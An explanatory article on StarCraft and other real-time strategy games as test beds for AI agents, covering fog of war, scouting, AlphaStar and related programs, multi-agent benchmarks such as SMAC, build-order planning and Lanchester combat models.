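# Real-time strategy games as tests of AI agents, and what makes a comparison with human players fair

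## What is a real-time strategy game, and why test AI on one?

Real-time strategy (RTS) games are video games about running an economy and fighting a war with it. Each player collects resources, puts up buildings and trains an army to defeat the others, and everyone acts at the same time instead of taking turns. Most AI research on these games uses StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998 and soon extended with the Brood War expansion, or its 2010 successor, StarCraft II. Researchers have tested programs on RTS games since the 2000s. These programs are called bots, whether they follow handwritten rules or use a trained neural network.

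### The first ten minutes of a match

In the standard competitive format, one player faces another, and each picks one of three factions, called races. Terran units are versatile, Protoss units are sturdy but need many resources to build, and Zerg units are weak and numerous and need few. Each player starts in a different part of the map with one main building and a few workers. The workers mine minerals, which almost everything requires, and vespene gas, which more advanced units and technologies also require. Players spend most of the first minute making more workers.

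*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives timings from a match in which its language-model program played Protoss against the game's built-in Zerg opponent. At 1:11 on the game clock, the program ordered a Gateway, the building that trains basic Protoss soldiers. At 2:01 it ordered a Cybernetics Core, which unlocks better ones. At 2:57, with 22 workers, it ordered a second main building beside fresh mineral deposits. Players call this expanding, and everyone has to do it eventually, because deposits run out and only so many workers can mine at one base without getting in each other's way. Expanding is also a gamble, because minerals used for a second base can't be used for soldiers. A player who expands early is therefore weaker for a few minutes and richer after that.

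Whether the gamble is safe depends on what the opponent is doing, which the player mostly cannot see. Under a rule called fog of war, players see enemy units only near their own units and buildings. So they scout by sending a worker or a cheap soldier across the map to see whether the opponent is also expanding or is preparing an attack.

The program's first heavy unit, an Immortal, went into production at 5:38, and the army marched at 7:33. In games between people, the first fight can come much sooner, since a player may rush, which means building a small army as fast as possible and attacking before the opponent has a defence. Once the armies meet, the player pulls back damaged units, picks targets and tries to catch the enemy in a narrow passage. This control of individual units is called micro. Macro means managing the economy, production, research and expansion. According to Ontañón,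 Synnaeve and colleagues in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, a player with good macro usually has the larger army, and one with good micro keeps units alive longer. Micro and macro compete for the player's time. During a battle, minerals pile up at home, and a player who watches the fighting for twenty seconds without ordering reinforcements loses twenty seconds of production.

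A player wins by destroying every building the opponent owns, though people usually concede well before that. The match above ended at 12:48.

These timings belong to one version of the game. StarCraft II at first gave each player 6 workers and later 12 (Marczewski, 2026, *Blizzard jednak się opamiętał i cofnął kontrowersyjną zmianę*). Patch 5.0.16 cut the number to 8 in the spring of 2026 (Blizzard, *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*), and Ma and colleagues' program started from 8. Many players disliked the slower opening. On 30 September Blizzard announced a patch that undoes most of the changes, which it planned to release after a few days on a test server (Kicevski, 2026, *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*). Comparisons of bots across studies need to account for the version, since starting with four extra workers makes everything happen earlier.

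### Measuring speed and skill

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), the game's count of the commands a player issues. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) put the human range in *StarCraft II* at about 30 to 300, roughly increasing with skill, with professionals often spiking above 500. Some of a fast player's commands have no effect. For example, clicking the same destination five times counts as five commands but moves the army only once. Effective actions per minute (EPM) excludes actions the game judges to have no effect. Neither number measures how precise an action was, which matters a good deal when one of the players is a program.

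For skill there are ratings. Blizzard's online service, Battle.net, gives each player a match-making rating (MMR), which rises with wins and falls with losses, and uses it to find opponents of similar strength. It also sorts players by MMR into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster. MMR resembles Elo, the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, Elo predicts for A an expected score of

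E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Draws are rare in StarCraft, so E is close to A's probability of winning. After the game A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. Beating a much weaker player therefore earns almost nothing.

AlphaStar, a neural-network program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached the Grandmaster league in StarCraft II in 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) gave an Elo rating of 936 to a version that had only learned to imitate human games, and 603 to the game's strongest computer opponent that does not cheat. For this gap of 333 points, 10^(−333/400) is about 0.147, so the formula predicts a win rate of 1/1.147, or 87 percent, for the AlphaStar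 version. The measured win rate for this kind of version against that opponent was also 87 percent. Some agreement is expected because ratings are calculated from game results, but the example shows how to convert a rating gap into a win rate. An MMR gap may not convert at the same rate, since the constant of 400 is specific to Elo.

Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula predicts that A will beat C even more often, which can be wrong in StarCraft.

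### Why researchers chose the genre

Plans in a real-time strategy game can beat one another in a cycle, so that none is best. In a simplified example, a rush tends to beat a player who expanded early and has few soldiers, heavy early defences tend to beat the rush, and the player who expanded tends to out-produce and beat one who put everything into defences. These cycles are a particular problem for programs that learn by self-play, meaning by playing against copies of themselves, a method that had worked very well in chess and Go. Such a program can learn to beat its latest copy, then the copy after that, and go round the cycle without improving, because it has forgotten how to handle the plan it started from. Vinyals and colleagues list these cycles among the features that made StarCraft worth attempting.

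Another difficulty is the long delay between a decision and its result. A game takes about ten minutes, tens of thousands of time-steps and thousands of actions. A player who picks the wrong kind of soldier in the third minute may find out only in the ninth, when the armies meet, and a win or loss at the end gives little sign of which choice was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Exploration is hard for a related reason. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse with aircraft, because it has not learned to use them, and trying things at random will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well.

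Players also have a very large number of options. At each step, AlphaStar chose a type of action from several hundred, any subset of its units to carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game again, which gives the well-known figure of about 10^26 combinations. For the interface that DeepMind had released two years earlier, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 10^8, because a program using it acted by choosing points on a coarse picture of the screen. For Brood War, Ontañón and colleagues estimated between 10^50 and 10^200, assuming that a program can give a separate order to each of 50 to 200 units at the same instant, with about ten options per unit. All three counts are reasonable, and they differ because each depends on the controls as much as on the game. Many of the options are also nearly identical, such as sending a soldier to one spot or to the spot beside it. No program can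 try every option, but the number of options is a poor guide to how hard the game is to play well.

Chess and Go, the classic tests, differ on almost every one of these points. Their players alternate, see the whole board and can think for minutes over a move. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that chess has about 35 possible moves per turn over 80 turns, and Go 30 to 300 over 150 to 200 turns. Brood War runs at 24 frames a second, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds, and a 25-minute game lasts about 36,000 frames. Both sides give orders at the same time, and the orders take time to complete. The usual estimates of possible positions are 10^50 for chess and 10^170 for Go. For StarCraft, counting only the locations of 400 units on a mid-sized map gives about 10^1685. Chess programs look ahead through moves and replies, but that method fails in an RTS game unless somebody first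 simplifies the game, for instance by grouping thousands of small orders into one large one.

People handled all this far better than programs did, at least until AlphaStar. That was part of the games' appeal as a test, since researchers could compare programs with millions of players, ranked from beginner to professional.

### The test beds

The earliest shared test bed was ORTS (Open Real-Time Strategy), an open-source game engine from Michael Buro's group at the University of Alberta. Researchers held contests on it from 2006 to 2009. Unlike ORTS, Brood War had a large community of human players. In 2009 volunteers released BWAPI, the Brood War Application Programming Interface, which lets a program read the visible units as data and give orders to each one directly. Two research conferences then began holding annual contests, AIIDE in 2010 and CIG in 2011.

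In August 2017, Blizzard and DeepMind released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE). It included an official interface to the game, Python tools called PySC2, some small training scenarios, and 65,000 recorded human games, with more than half a million promised within weeks (DeepMind, 2017). PySC2 shows a program the map as a stack of coarse grids, such as one for terrain height and one for unit type. The program acts through commands modelled on the human mouse and keyboard.

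Two other test beds appear often in the literature. microRTS, by Santiago Ontañón, is a simplified game with a small grid and only a few kinds of unit, so researchers can run many matches with little computing power. Red Alert, a 1996 game from Westwood Studios, is available through OpenRA, an open-source recreation of its engine that anyone can modify.

StarCraft II also has a built-in AI opponent, which follows handcrafted rules at ten fixed difficulty levels: Very Easy, Easy, Medium, Hard, Harder, Very Hard, Elite, and then three that Blizzard labels as cheaters. According to the StarCraft Wiki, the first of these three can see the other player's units through the fog, and the next can also mine extra resources. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) reports that in an early version of the game, the top level's workers brought back 40 percent more minerals per trip.

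Extra resources seem to help an opponent more than extra vision does. In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025), a language-model system playing Protoss against Zerg won 82 percent of its games at level 7. It won 68 percent at level 8, where the opponent gains vision, and 20 percent at level 9, where the opponent also gains resources. The system's win rate fell just as steeply at level 9 in its other Protoss match-ups.

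The built-in AI is convenient because it is fast, free and the same for every laboratory. But Vinyals and colleagues noted when they introduced SC2LE that it uses a narrow range of strategies and is easy to exploit. A bot can beat level 7 by finding one plan that the built-in AI's rules handle badly, so it has to play people to earn a place on the human ladder.

### Hands and eyes

Matching a program fairly against people is harder in StarCraft than in chess, where someone can move the pieces for the program without changing the game. Blizzard designed StarCraft for players who see one screenful of the map at a time, use a mouse and keyboard, and need a fraction of a second to react. A unit's value depends on how well such a player can control it. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that removing these human limits "changes the nature of the game", and that there is no generally accepted notion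 of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers. A bot can give every soldier a new, exact order several times a second without breaking any rule of StarCraft, and can beat a professional this way with a plan that any decent amateur would recognise as poor.

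## What does a player have to do when most of the map is hidden?

The right army to build depends on what the opponent is building out of sight, and controlling an army well is little help if it is the wrong one. A building that a scout glimpses in the fourth minute may be the only clue to an attack in the seventh. Between glimpses, the player has to rely on old sightings and guess what has changed since.

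### Why the history matters

Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has the following parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states. A state records everything on the map, including what the fog covers.
- *A* is the set of actions.
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- *Ω* is the set of possible observations, and *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) is the probability of observing *o* once action *a* has led to state *s′*.
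- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward. In StarCraft it is usually 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ends.
- *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The player wants a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … as large as possible. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar with no discount (*γ* = 1) because the goal was to win, however long it took.

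"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action. If players could see the state, they could forget how it came about. Under fog they cannot see it, which is why Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, define a policy as a function of all the observations and actions so far. (Their definition covers a team of agents. With a team of one it becomes the POMDP above.)

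A player has to remember what it has seen and done. Two players six minutes into a game might see exactly the same thing: their own base, and fog everywhere else. But two minutes earlier, one player's scout saw a Stargate, the building that makes Protoss aircraft, while the other's saw a second main building and hardly any soldiers. The first player needs defences against aircraft, and the second should probably attack. A policy that uses only the current observation must give both players the same order, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Past actions matter too, because not having seen an enemy expansion is informative only if a scout went to look.

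In principle, a player can boil the whole history down to a belief *b*(*s*), the probability of each state given everything so far. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σₛ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum moves the old belief forward in time, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. StarCraft has far too many states for any program to store such a belief, so programs approximate it.

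The POMDP also treats the opponent as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) instead uses a partially observable stochastic game, in which every player has an observation function and a reward. This model is closer to StarCraft, where the opponent is also guessing and may be trying to mislead the player.

How much players have to guess depends on how much information the game provides. In Generals.io, a simple online strategy game, players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that players can use those totals to tell whether the opponent is expanding and to work out the largest army that could be at the opponent's base. StarCraft has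 no such scoreboard during play, so players have to divert resources to scouting for most of what they learn.

### Is a scout worth the cost?

Suppose that a player must choose between building defences and expanding, and that the opponent has already decided either to rush or to expand. The player puts the probability of a rush at 0.3. These chances of winning are invented for the example:

| Player's choice | Opponent rushes | Opponent expands |
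|---|---|---|
| Build defences | 70% | 40% |
| Expand | 20% | 55% |

Without a scout, a player who builds defences wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 percent of games, and one who expands wins 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 55 = 44.5 percent. The player should build defences even though a rush is the less likely opening, because preparing for the wrong opening lowers the chance of winning by 50 percentage points against a rush and by only 15 against an expansion.

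If scouting is always accurate, the player can choose correctly every time and wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 55 = 59.5 percent of games, a gain of 10.5 percentage points over not scouting. If sending a worker to scout lowers the win rate by 2 points through lost mining, the net gain is 8.5 points.

More generally, let *p* be the probability of a rush, *L*ᵣ and *L*ₑ the losses from being wrong about a rush and about an expansion, and *c* the cost of the scout. The net value of looking is

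min(*p* *L*ᵣ, (1 − *p*) *L*ₑ) − *c*

The first term is the expected loss from the better of the two choices without scouting, and a perfect scout removes that loss. With the numbers above, scouting is worthwhile when *p* is between 4 and about 87 percent. Outside that range, the player is already sure enough of the opponent's plan that scouting isn't worth the worker's time.

A real scout can miss a rush because the opponent may kill the worker or hide the buildings for the rush outside the main base, which players call a proxy. Suppose the scout finds a rush 80 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. When it finds nothing, the probability of a rush drops from 0.3 to 0.06/0.76, or about 8 percent, and the player should expand. But in 6 games out of 100, the player expands into a rush that the scout missed and loses 50 points, which averages 3 points a game. Scouting is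 now worth 7.5 points, or 5.5 after subtracting the 2 points lost by scouting.

The example treats *p* as fixed, but in a real game the opponent chooses it. Someone who knows that a player rarely scouts should rush more often. A program that rarely scouts can therefore do well against strangers and then lose repeatedly to a person who has studied its games.

### Memory and prediction

AlphaStar deals with the fog mainly through memory. Its policy takes as input every observation and action since the start of the game. A recurrent network called a long short-term memory (LSTM) makes this practical by carrying a list of numbers from one step to the next and updating it each time. Training determines what those numbers record, favouring whatever helps the program imitate people and, later, win. The network also has to make up for some details of enemy units that are hidden when the units are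 outside AlphaStar's camera view.

Handwritten Brood War bots usually use a cruder method, storing the last place they saw each enemy unit and deleting the entry if they return and find nothing there. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) built a "defogger", a neural network that estimates what is under the fog now or will be there up to 30 seconds later. They used a collection of 65,000 human games. A recorded game contains both what each player saw and what was on the map, so training can compare every guess with the truth. The network estimates how many units of each type are in each large square of the map, ignoring their health and exact position. People seem to guess at a similar level of detail.

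The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of predicted units that exist with the share of real units that were predicted, and has a maximum of 1. For hidden units 15 seconds ahead, on the finer of two grids, the best handwritten rule scored 0.26 and the best network 0.48. The gap was much smaller for the types of building the opponent owned, at 0.88 against 0.94. Buildings don't usually move, and a player can infer many of them from the rules of the game, since seeing an advanced unit proves that the opponent has the building that unlocks it.

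### How much does the fog cost?

Synnaeve and colleagues then gave the predictions to a strong rule-based bot and, as a control, gave the same bot the true positions of hidden units. The bot played Zerg against past winners and high finishers of bot competitions, with 1,820 games in each condition. With normal vision, it won 61 percent of its games. The table shows its win rates when different parts of the bot used the extra information.

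| Extra information | Fighting only | Building only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Network's guess, now | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Network's guess, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Network's guess, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |

Removing the fog completely added 11 points, and the best use of the network added 5. Surprisingly, the bot did slightly worse with true information in the top-left case, at 57 percent. Synnaeve and colleagues had not changed the bot's rules, which were already tuned for normal vision. The network's guesses caused a further problem because they fluctuated. A low guess of enemy strength sent the army forward, then a higher one pulled it back, and the bot lost soldiers through these reversals. Such errors tend to even out over time when the bot is deciding what to build.

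So perfect sight gained this particular bot 11 points, and a program that had learned to use the information might gain more. As a rough comparison, the win rate of Ahn and colleagues' system fell by 14 points when the built-in Zerg opponent could see through the fog, although that opponent presumably makes limited use of what it sees.

### Learning when to look

Memory and prediction only help with what a program has already seen. To get new information it has to scout, and the simplest way is to script the scouting by hand. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Zerg program without fog and then added a scouting module for games with fog. The module sends slow flying units called Overlords to a fixed list of places. It continually updates its estimates of the enemy's numbers, and a network predicts where the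 enemy units are.

Learning to scout is harder, because the player gives something up at once and may benefit only minutes later, if at all. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, judged from AlphaStar's published games that it rarely scouted effectively. They linked this to its losses against the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss opponent sneaks in and builds armed towers beside the player's base. Their own program, ROA-Star, later won at least half of its games in 20-game series against three professionals. It has two additions meant to make its scouting more effective.

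Huang and colleagues trained a model of the opponent on about 121,000 recorded human games. Its input is only what a player can see of the enemy, and it predicts the rest: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies they are researching, and whether they have important buildings outside their main base. The policy receives the model's compressed summary of the opponent's strategy as an extra input.

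The other addition is a reward for scouting. During training, the system measures how wrong the model's predictions are with the cross-entropy

*H*(*t*) = −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for whatever is true and 0 otherwise, and *P*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the opponent has a building that the model thought only 10 percent likely. That contributes −ln 0.1, or 2.3, to *H*. If a scout finds evidence that raises the estimate to 90 percent, the contribution falls to 0.1. Every 30 seconds, the program earns a reward equal to the largest fall in *H* during that interval. There is no penalty when *H* rises, because games become harder to predict as they go on. In effect, the program gets paid for looks that improve its picture of the opponent, and earns nothing for sending a scout to confirm what the model already predicted.

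Huang and colleagues tested both additions together on their own copy of AlphaStar, trained for five days, against opponents that each followed one fixed strategy. The win rate rose from 22 to 52 percent against an attack built around Stalkers, a mobile Protoss soldier, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other strategies. The program also changed what it built to suit the opponent, for example making more static defences against invisible soldiers. In 2,000 games between versions with and without the additions, the version with them found new enemy buildings much sooner. Because the additions were tested together, the win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from scouting more and how much from interpreting the same sightings better.

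In another comparison, the researchers plotted the internal values of both programs as they played against four different opponents. By the sixth minute, the games formed clearly separate groups in the plot of ROA-Star's opponent model, but showed no obvious grouping in the plot of the AlphaStar copy's memory. A two-dimensional plot can hide much of the structure in a large network, but the result fits the idea that training a program only to win may not teach it to track what its opponent is doing.

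### Seeing the opponent's side during training

ROA-Star's scouting reward depends on the truth about the opponent, which is available only in training. AlphaStar's training used hidden information in a different place. While the policy chose the actions, a second function, called the value function, estimated the likely result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1. Training makes an action more likely when things turn out better than this estimate and less likely when they turn out worse. In its simplest form, the change to the policy is proportional to

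(*G* − *V*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *G* is the result, *V* the estimate, and *π*(*a* | *s*) the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the network to make that action more likely.

Fog makes the value function *V* unreliable. Suppose a player's own position looks the same in two games, but the opponent has a huge hidden army in one and almost nothing in the other. An estimate based only on the player's view must be the same for both, say 0. The player then loses the first game (−1) and wins the second (1) almost regardless of what it does, so training strongly discourages its actions in the first and strongly reinforces the same actions in the second. If the value function also receives the opponent's observations, it can predict −0.9 and 0.9. The error is then only 0.1 in either game, and it depends much more on the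 player's own choices.

In an ablation by Vinyals and colleagues, the version trained with the opponent's observations won 82 percent of its games on average, compared with 22 percent for the version trained without them. The simplified experiment used one map, with Protoss on both sides and a fixed set of ten opponents to train against. The effect on learning was very large in this setup, but the extra information might have mattered more or less to the finished AlphaStar.

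Both versions played under the same fog, so this is not cheating at play time. The policy never received the opponent's observations. The value function did, but it doesn't choose actions and isn't needed after training. A person does something similar by studying recorded games with the fog turned off, then playing the next match under normal rules. In both cases, the player carries over general knowledge of which hidden armies tend to go with which visible signs.

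Petran and Edelkamp found a related difference between training and play in a recent study of a game far simpler than StarCraft. Two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each can see only a short distance. One kind of agent has a network that predicts where its opponent is heading and produces a map of likely destinations. To find out when the predictions mattered, the researchers blanked out this map after training. Where food was dense, the agent kept its advantage, so the predictions had mostly helped it to learn. Where food was sparse, it also needed them during play, though less when the researchers thinned the fog. The predictions gave no advantage against an opponent that simply followed the agent around.

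### Do the benchmarks test this?

Researchers call this use of hidden information "centralised training with decentralised execution". Its most popular test has been the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small StarCraft II battles with no bases or economy. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the built-in AI controls the enemy. In principle, SMAC therefore tests how well programs act on partial information.

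Ellis and colleagues checked this by training agents that received only the time step and their own identity number, so they couldn't react to anything and could only learn a schedule of moves. On several maps, these agents did as well as agents with normal sight when both used MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm. Across the two algorithms the researchers tried, there were only four maps where the agents without sight failed to learn a good policy at all.

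Every SMAC battle starts with the same units in the same places, and little in it is random. If nothing varied, some fixed sequence of moves would do as well as any policy that responds to what it observes. Units also see further than they can shoot and start close to the enemy, so most of what they need to know is in view. Ellis and colleagues argue that hidden information makes a team task harder only if it affects what an agent should do, the agent can't work it out alone, and a teammate can see it.

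The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws each team at random and varies the starting positions, sometimes placing enemies on all sides. It also gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. The agents that could not see the map failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps.

In an optional harder version, the first soldier to spot an enemy continues to see it, but the others may never see it, even at close range. Trained teams came close to solving some of these battles when every soldier could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first soldier to spot an enemy could see it. The two settings gave similar results unless Ellis and colleagues also withheld the game's list of legal targets.

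SMACv2 therefore requires agents to look, but they don't have to choose between scouting and mining or work out which opening the enemy has picked. The enemy's behaviour is another weakness of these tests. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that SMAC's default opponent varies so little that algorithms learn to exploit its quirks, and adds a mixture of scripted opponents.

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves further towards strategy with 12 scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. The maps are much larger, units have more abilities, and the enemy changes its behaviour in response to the player. In one scenario, 14 enemy units attack the player's main building while the player's seven soldiers are too far away to save it. The player wins by threatening the enemy's base, which makes the attackers turn back. Because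 some are faster than others, they arrive in small groups that the seven soldiers can beat.

Nearly 80 percent of the combinations of 21 learning algorithms and 12 scenarios never produced a win, and language models succeeded in 3 of 432 trials. Some wins also came in ways the designers had not intended. One algorithm won 93 percent of its games in a scenario without using the stratagem at all. Hong and colleagues therefore added measures of behaviour, such as how often units approach the key target and how often they use special abilities. In a scenario about trapping enemies behind a gate, a human expert used the gate's controls twice per game, while the learning algorithms ranged from 0 to 600 times.

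HLSMAC requires more planning than SMAC, but it may not require much more inference about a hidden opponent. Each scenario has fixed forces and a scripted enemy, so a program that plays it thousands of times could learn by trial and error what triggers the enemy's retreat. Running Ellis and colleagues' blindfold test on HLSMAC would be a good way to find out how much the agents need to see.

*RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tests scouting more directly, using the open-source RTS game Beyond All Reason. In one of its five mini-games, the player must destroy a building inside a fortified base, and only scouting reveals the defences. Fog is on in only two of the mini-games, but the tasks differ too, so comparing their win rates would not isolate the effect of fog. People who played the scouting game through the same interface as the programs won all their games at the two easier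 levels and 70 percent at the hardest, so a player who scouts can learn enough to win.

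## How do the economy and the control of units decide a game?

Knowing what the opponent is building helps only a player who can pay for the right army and then fight well with it. The income to pay for it comes from workers. In Brood War a worker costs 50 minerals and takes 300 frames, or 12.5 seconds, to train. *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (Churchill and Buro, 2011) puts a worker's income at 0.045 minerals per frame, or about one mineral a second, a figure taken from professional games. At that rate a worker earns back its price after 46 seconds of mining.

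### Workers now or soldiers now

Players can spend this income on more workers, who bring in more income. A Terran or Protoss main building trains only one worker at a time, so a player with one base gains about five workers a minute, however many minerals the player has. Without that limit, a player who spent every mineral on workers would double the workforce about every 40 seconds. Growing faster requires more main buildings, which is another reason to expand.

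Workers also have to compete with soldiers for minerals. Suppose a player has eight workers and 50 minerals. Plan A spends everything on Zealots, basic Protoss soldiers that cost 100 minerals each. Plan B trains four more workers, one after another, and spends the rest on Zealots. Using Churchill and Buro's income figure, and ignoring the buildings and time needed to train Zealots, the two plans can afford this many:

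| Time from now | Plan A: soldiers only | Plan B: four more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 Zealots | 4 Zealots |
| 2 minutes | 10 Zealots | 12 Zealots |
| 3 minutes | 16 Zealots | 20 Zealots |

Plan B overtakes Plan A after about 78 seconds, so the right choice depends on when the armies will meet, which the opponent partly controls. Technology is a similar gamble, but it produces better soldiers instead of more of them. A second base is a larger gamble than four workers because it costs more and takes longer to recover its cost.

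### Build orders as a scheduling problem

A build order is the sequence in which a player buys things at the start of a game. Churchill and Buro treated finding a good one as a scheduling problem, where the goal is to complete a given list of units and buildings as soon as possible.

In their model, each purchase has a duration, things it requires, things it borrows, things it uses up and things it produces. A Dragoon, a ranged Protoss soldier, takes 600 frames. It requires a Cybernetics Core, which can serve any number of Dragoons at once. It borrows a Gateway, which can't train anything else in the meantime. It uses up 125 minerals, 50 gas and 2 supply. (Supply is the allowance that limits how many units a player can have, and players raise it by constructing more buildings.)

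The program searches through possible sequences and keeps the fastest complete plan so far. For each unfinished plan, it calculates the least time the rest could take, either by adding up the build times of prerequisites that must follow one another or by calculating how long the workers need to gather the resources. If the time already used plus this minimum exceeds the total time of the fastest plan so far, the program abandons that branch. The minimum is never too high, so abandoning these branches can't discard the best plan.

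The program also doesn't treat waiting as a separate option. After choosing the next purchase, it skips to the first frame when the player can make it, because delaying a purchase can't complete a fixed list any sooner. For long lists, Churchill and Buro made the program buy some things in pairs, as professionals often do, which greatly reduced the search and made the plans only slightly longer.

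The planner was tested on 520 build orders from 100 recorded games by professional and other high-level Protoss players. It had to produce whatever the player had built, in stages of up to two minutes. For build orders shorter than 250 seconds, its plans were at least as fast as the player's about 90 percent of the time. For those between 250 and 500 seconds, three quarters of its plans took at most 4 percent longer than the player's. Finding a plan usually took a small fraction of the time needed to carry it out, so a bot could plan the next stage while working on the current one.

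Churchill and Buro point out that this comparison favours the program, because it had the final list from the start, while a player may have changed plans halfway through. More importantly, somebody still has to choose the list, because the planner can find the fastest way to build four Dragoons but can't judge whether building them is a good idea. Even finding an optimized order for an arbitrary goal is still an open problem, according to Stanley and Churchill in *Search Ordering for StarCraft Build Order Optimization*.

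### Getting more out of the same army

Players control units on a much shorter timescale than they set strategy. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that players change strategy about every three minutes, but change what an individual unit is doing about every second.

A soldier with one hit point left shoots as hard as a healthy one, and much of micro follows from this. Killing one enemy is better than wounding five, so players concentrate their fire. *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2015) gives the example of one healthy Marine, a basic Terran soldier, against two Marines at half health. Both sides have the same total health, but the pair kill the lone Marine in the time it takes to kill one of them, so the other survives. Players can also concentrate too much fire. If ten soldiers shoot at a target that three could kill, they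 waste seven shots.

For the same reason, players pull badly damaged soldiers out of the fight. The enemy then has to chase them or choose new targets, and the damaged soldiers can come back and keep shooting. Fast soldiers with long-range weapons can repeatedly shoot and step back from slower enemies, which players call kiting.

Positioning matters too. Some weapons damage everything in an area, so soldiers facing them should spread out. An army in a narrow passage can use only the soldiers at its front. Attacking from several sides brings more of its weapons within range at once.

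### How much economy is good control worth?

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battles in 1916 that gives a rough exchange rate between control and numbers. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of soldiers in two armies. Each soldier in the first army kills enemies at rate α, and each soldier in the second at rate β. If everyone can always fire at someone, then

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

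Multiply the first equation by α*A* and the second by β*B*. Both right-hand sides become −αβ*AB*, so

α*A* d*A*/d*t* = β*B* d*B*/d*t*

This means α*A*² − β*B*² stays the same throughout the battle. The first army wins if α*A*² is larger than β*B*² at the start. If the numbers and rates are equal, the armies destroy each other.

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger army does more damage and also spreads the enemy's damage over more soldiers. If the soldiers are equally strong, an army of 10 beats an army of 8 with √(100 − 64) = 6 soldiers left.

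If better control gives each soldier in an army 20 percent more effective firepower, that army can match an otherwise equal enemy √1.2 ≈ 1.095 times its size. The better control is therefore worth about 9.5 percent more soldiers, or about 190 minerals for an army that costs 2,000. An army that faces 50 percent more soldiers needs 1.5² = 2.25 times the enemy's firepower per soldier to draw, and slightly more to win. Dodging counts as firepower here because reducing the enemy's effective firepower (β) has the same effect on who wins as raising one's own (α).

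The square law probably overstates the value of numbers in StarCraft. Lanchester's linear law describes battles in which soldiers fight one against one while the rest wait their turn. The army with the larger α*A* wins, so dividing an army does not weaken it, and 20 percent more firepower per soldier helps as much as 20 percent more soldiers. Both laws are special cases of a comparison between α*A*ⁿ and β*B*ⁿ, with n = 1 for the linear law and n = 2 for the square law. In simulated Brood War battles, Stanescu and colleagues found that an exponent of about 1.56 gave the best predictions when the same exponent was used for every battle.

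| Exponent *n* | Extra soldiers that 20% more firepower is worth | Firepower needed to match 50% more soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear law) | 20% | 1.5 times |
| 1.56 (StarCraft, on average) | 12% | 1.9 times |
| 2 (square law) | 9.5% | 2.25 times |

After two minutes in the earlier example, Plan B had 12 Zealots and Plan A had 10. Plan A would need 44 percent more firepower per Zealot to draw under the square law, but only 20 percent more under the linear law. The lower figure may be more accurate here because Zealots fight hand to hand, and some of them often have to wait behind others.

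Lanchester's equations assume identical soldiers and no reinforcements, and leave out terrain, positions, retreat, healing and weapons that hit an area. Stanescu and colleagues extended the equations to mixed armies by averaging the strengths of different unit types, and to injured units by counting each in proportion to its remaining health. With unit strengths learned from 500 simulated battles, their version correctly predicted the winner of 93 percent of new ones.

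A bot called UAlbertaBot then used the Lanchester model to decide when to attack or retreat. In 200 games against each of six strong bots, it won 61 percent when it made this decision by simulating the battle, 64 percent when it used the Lanchester model with standard unit strengths, and 70 percent when the model used strengths learned from earlier battles against each opponent. The learned strengths for the same unit can differ between players, because a player who controls a Marine well kills more enemies with it.

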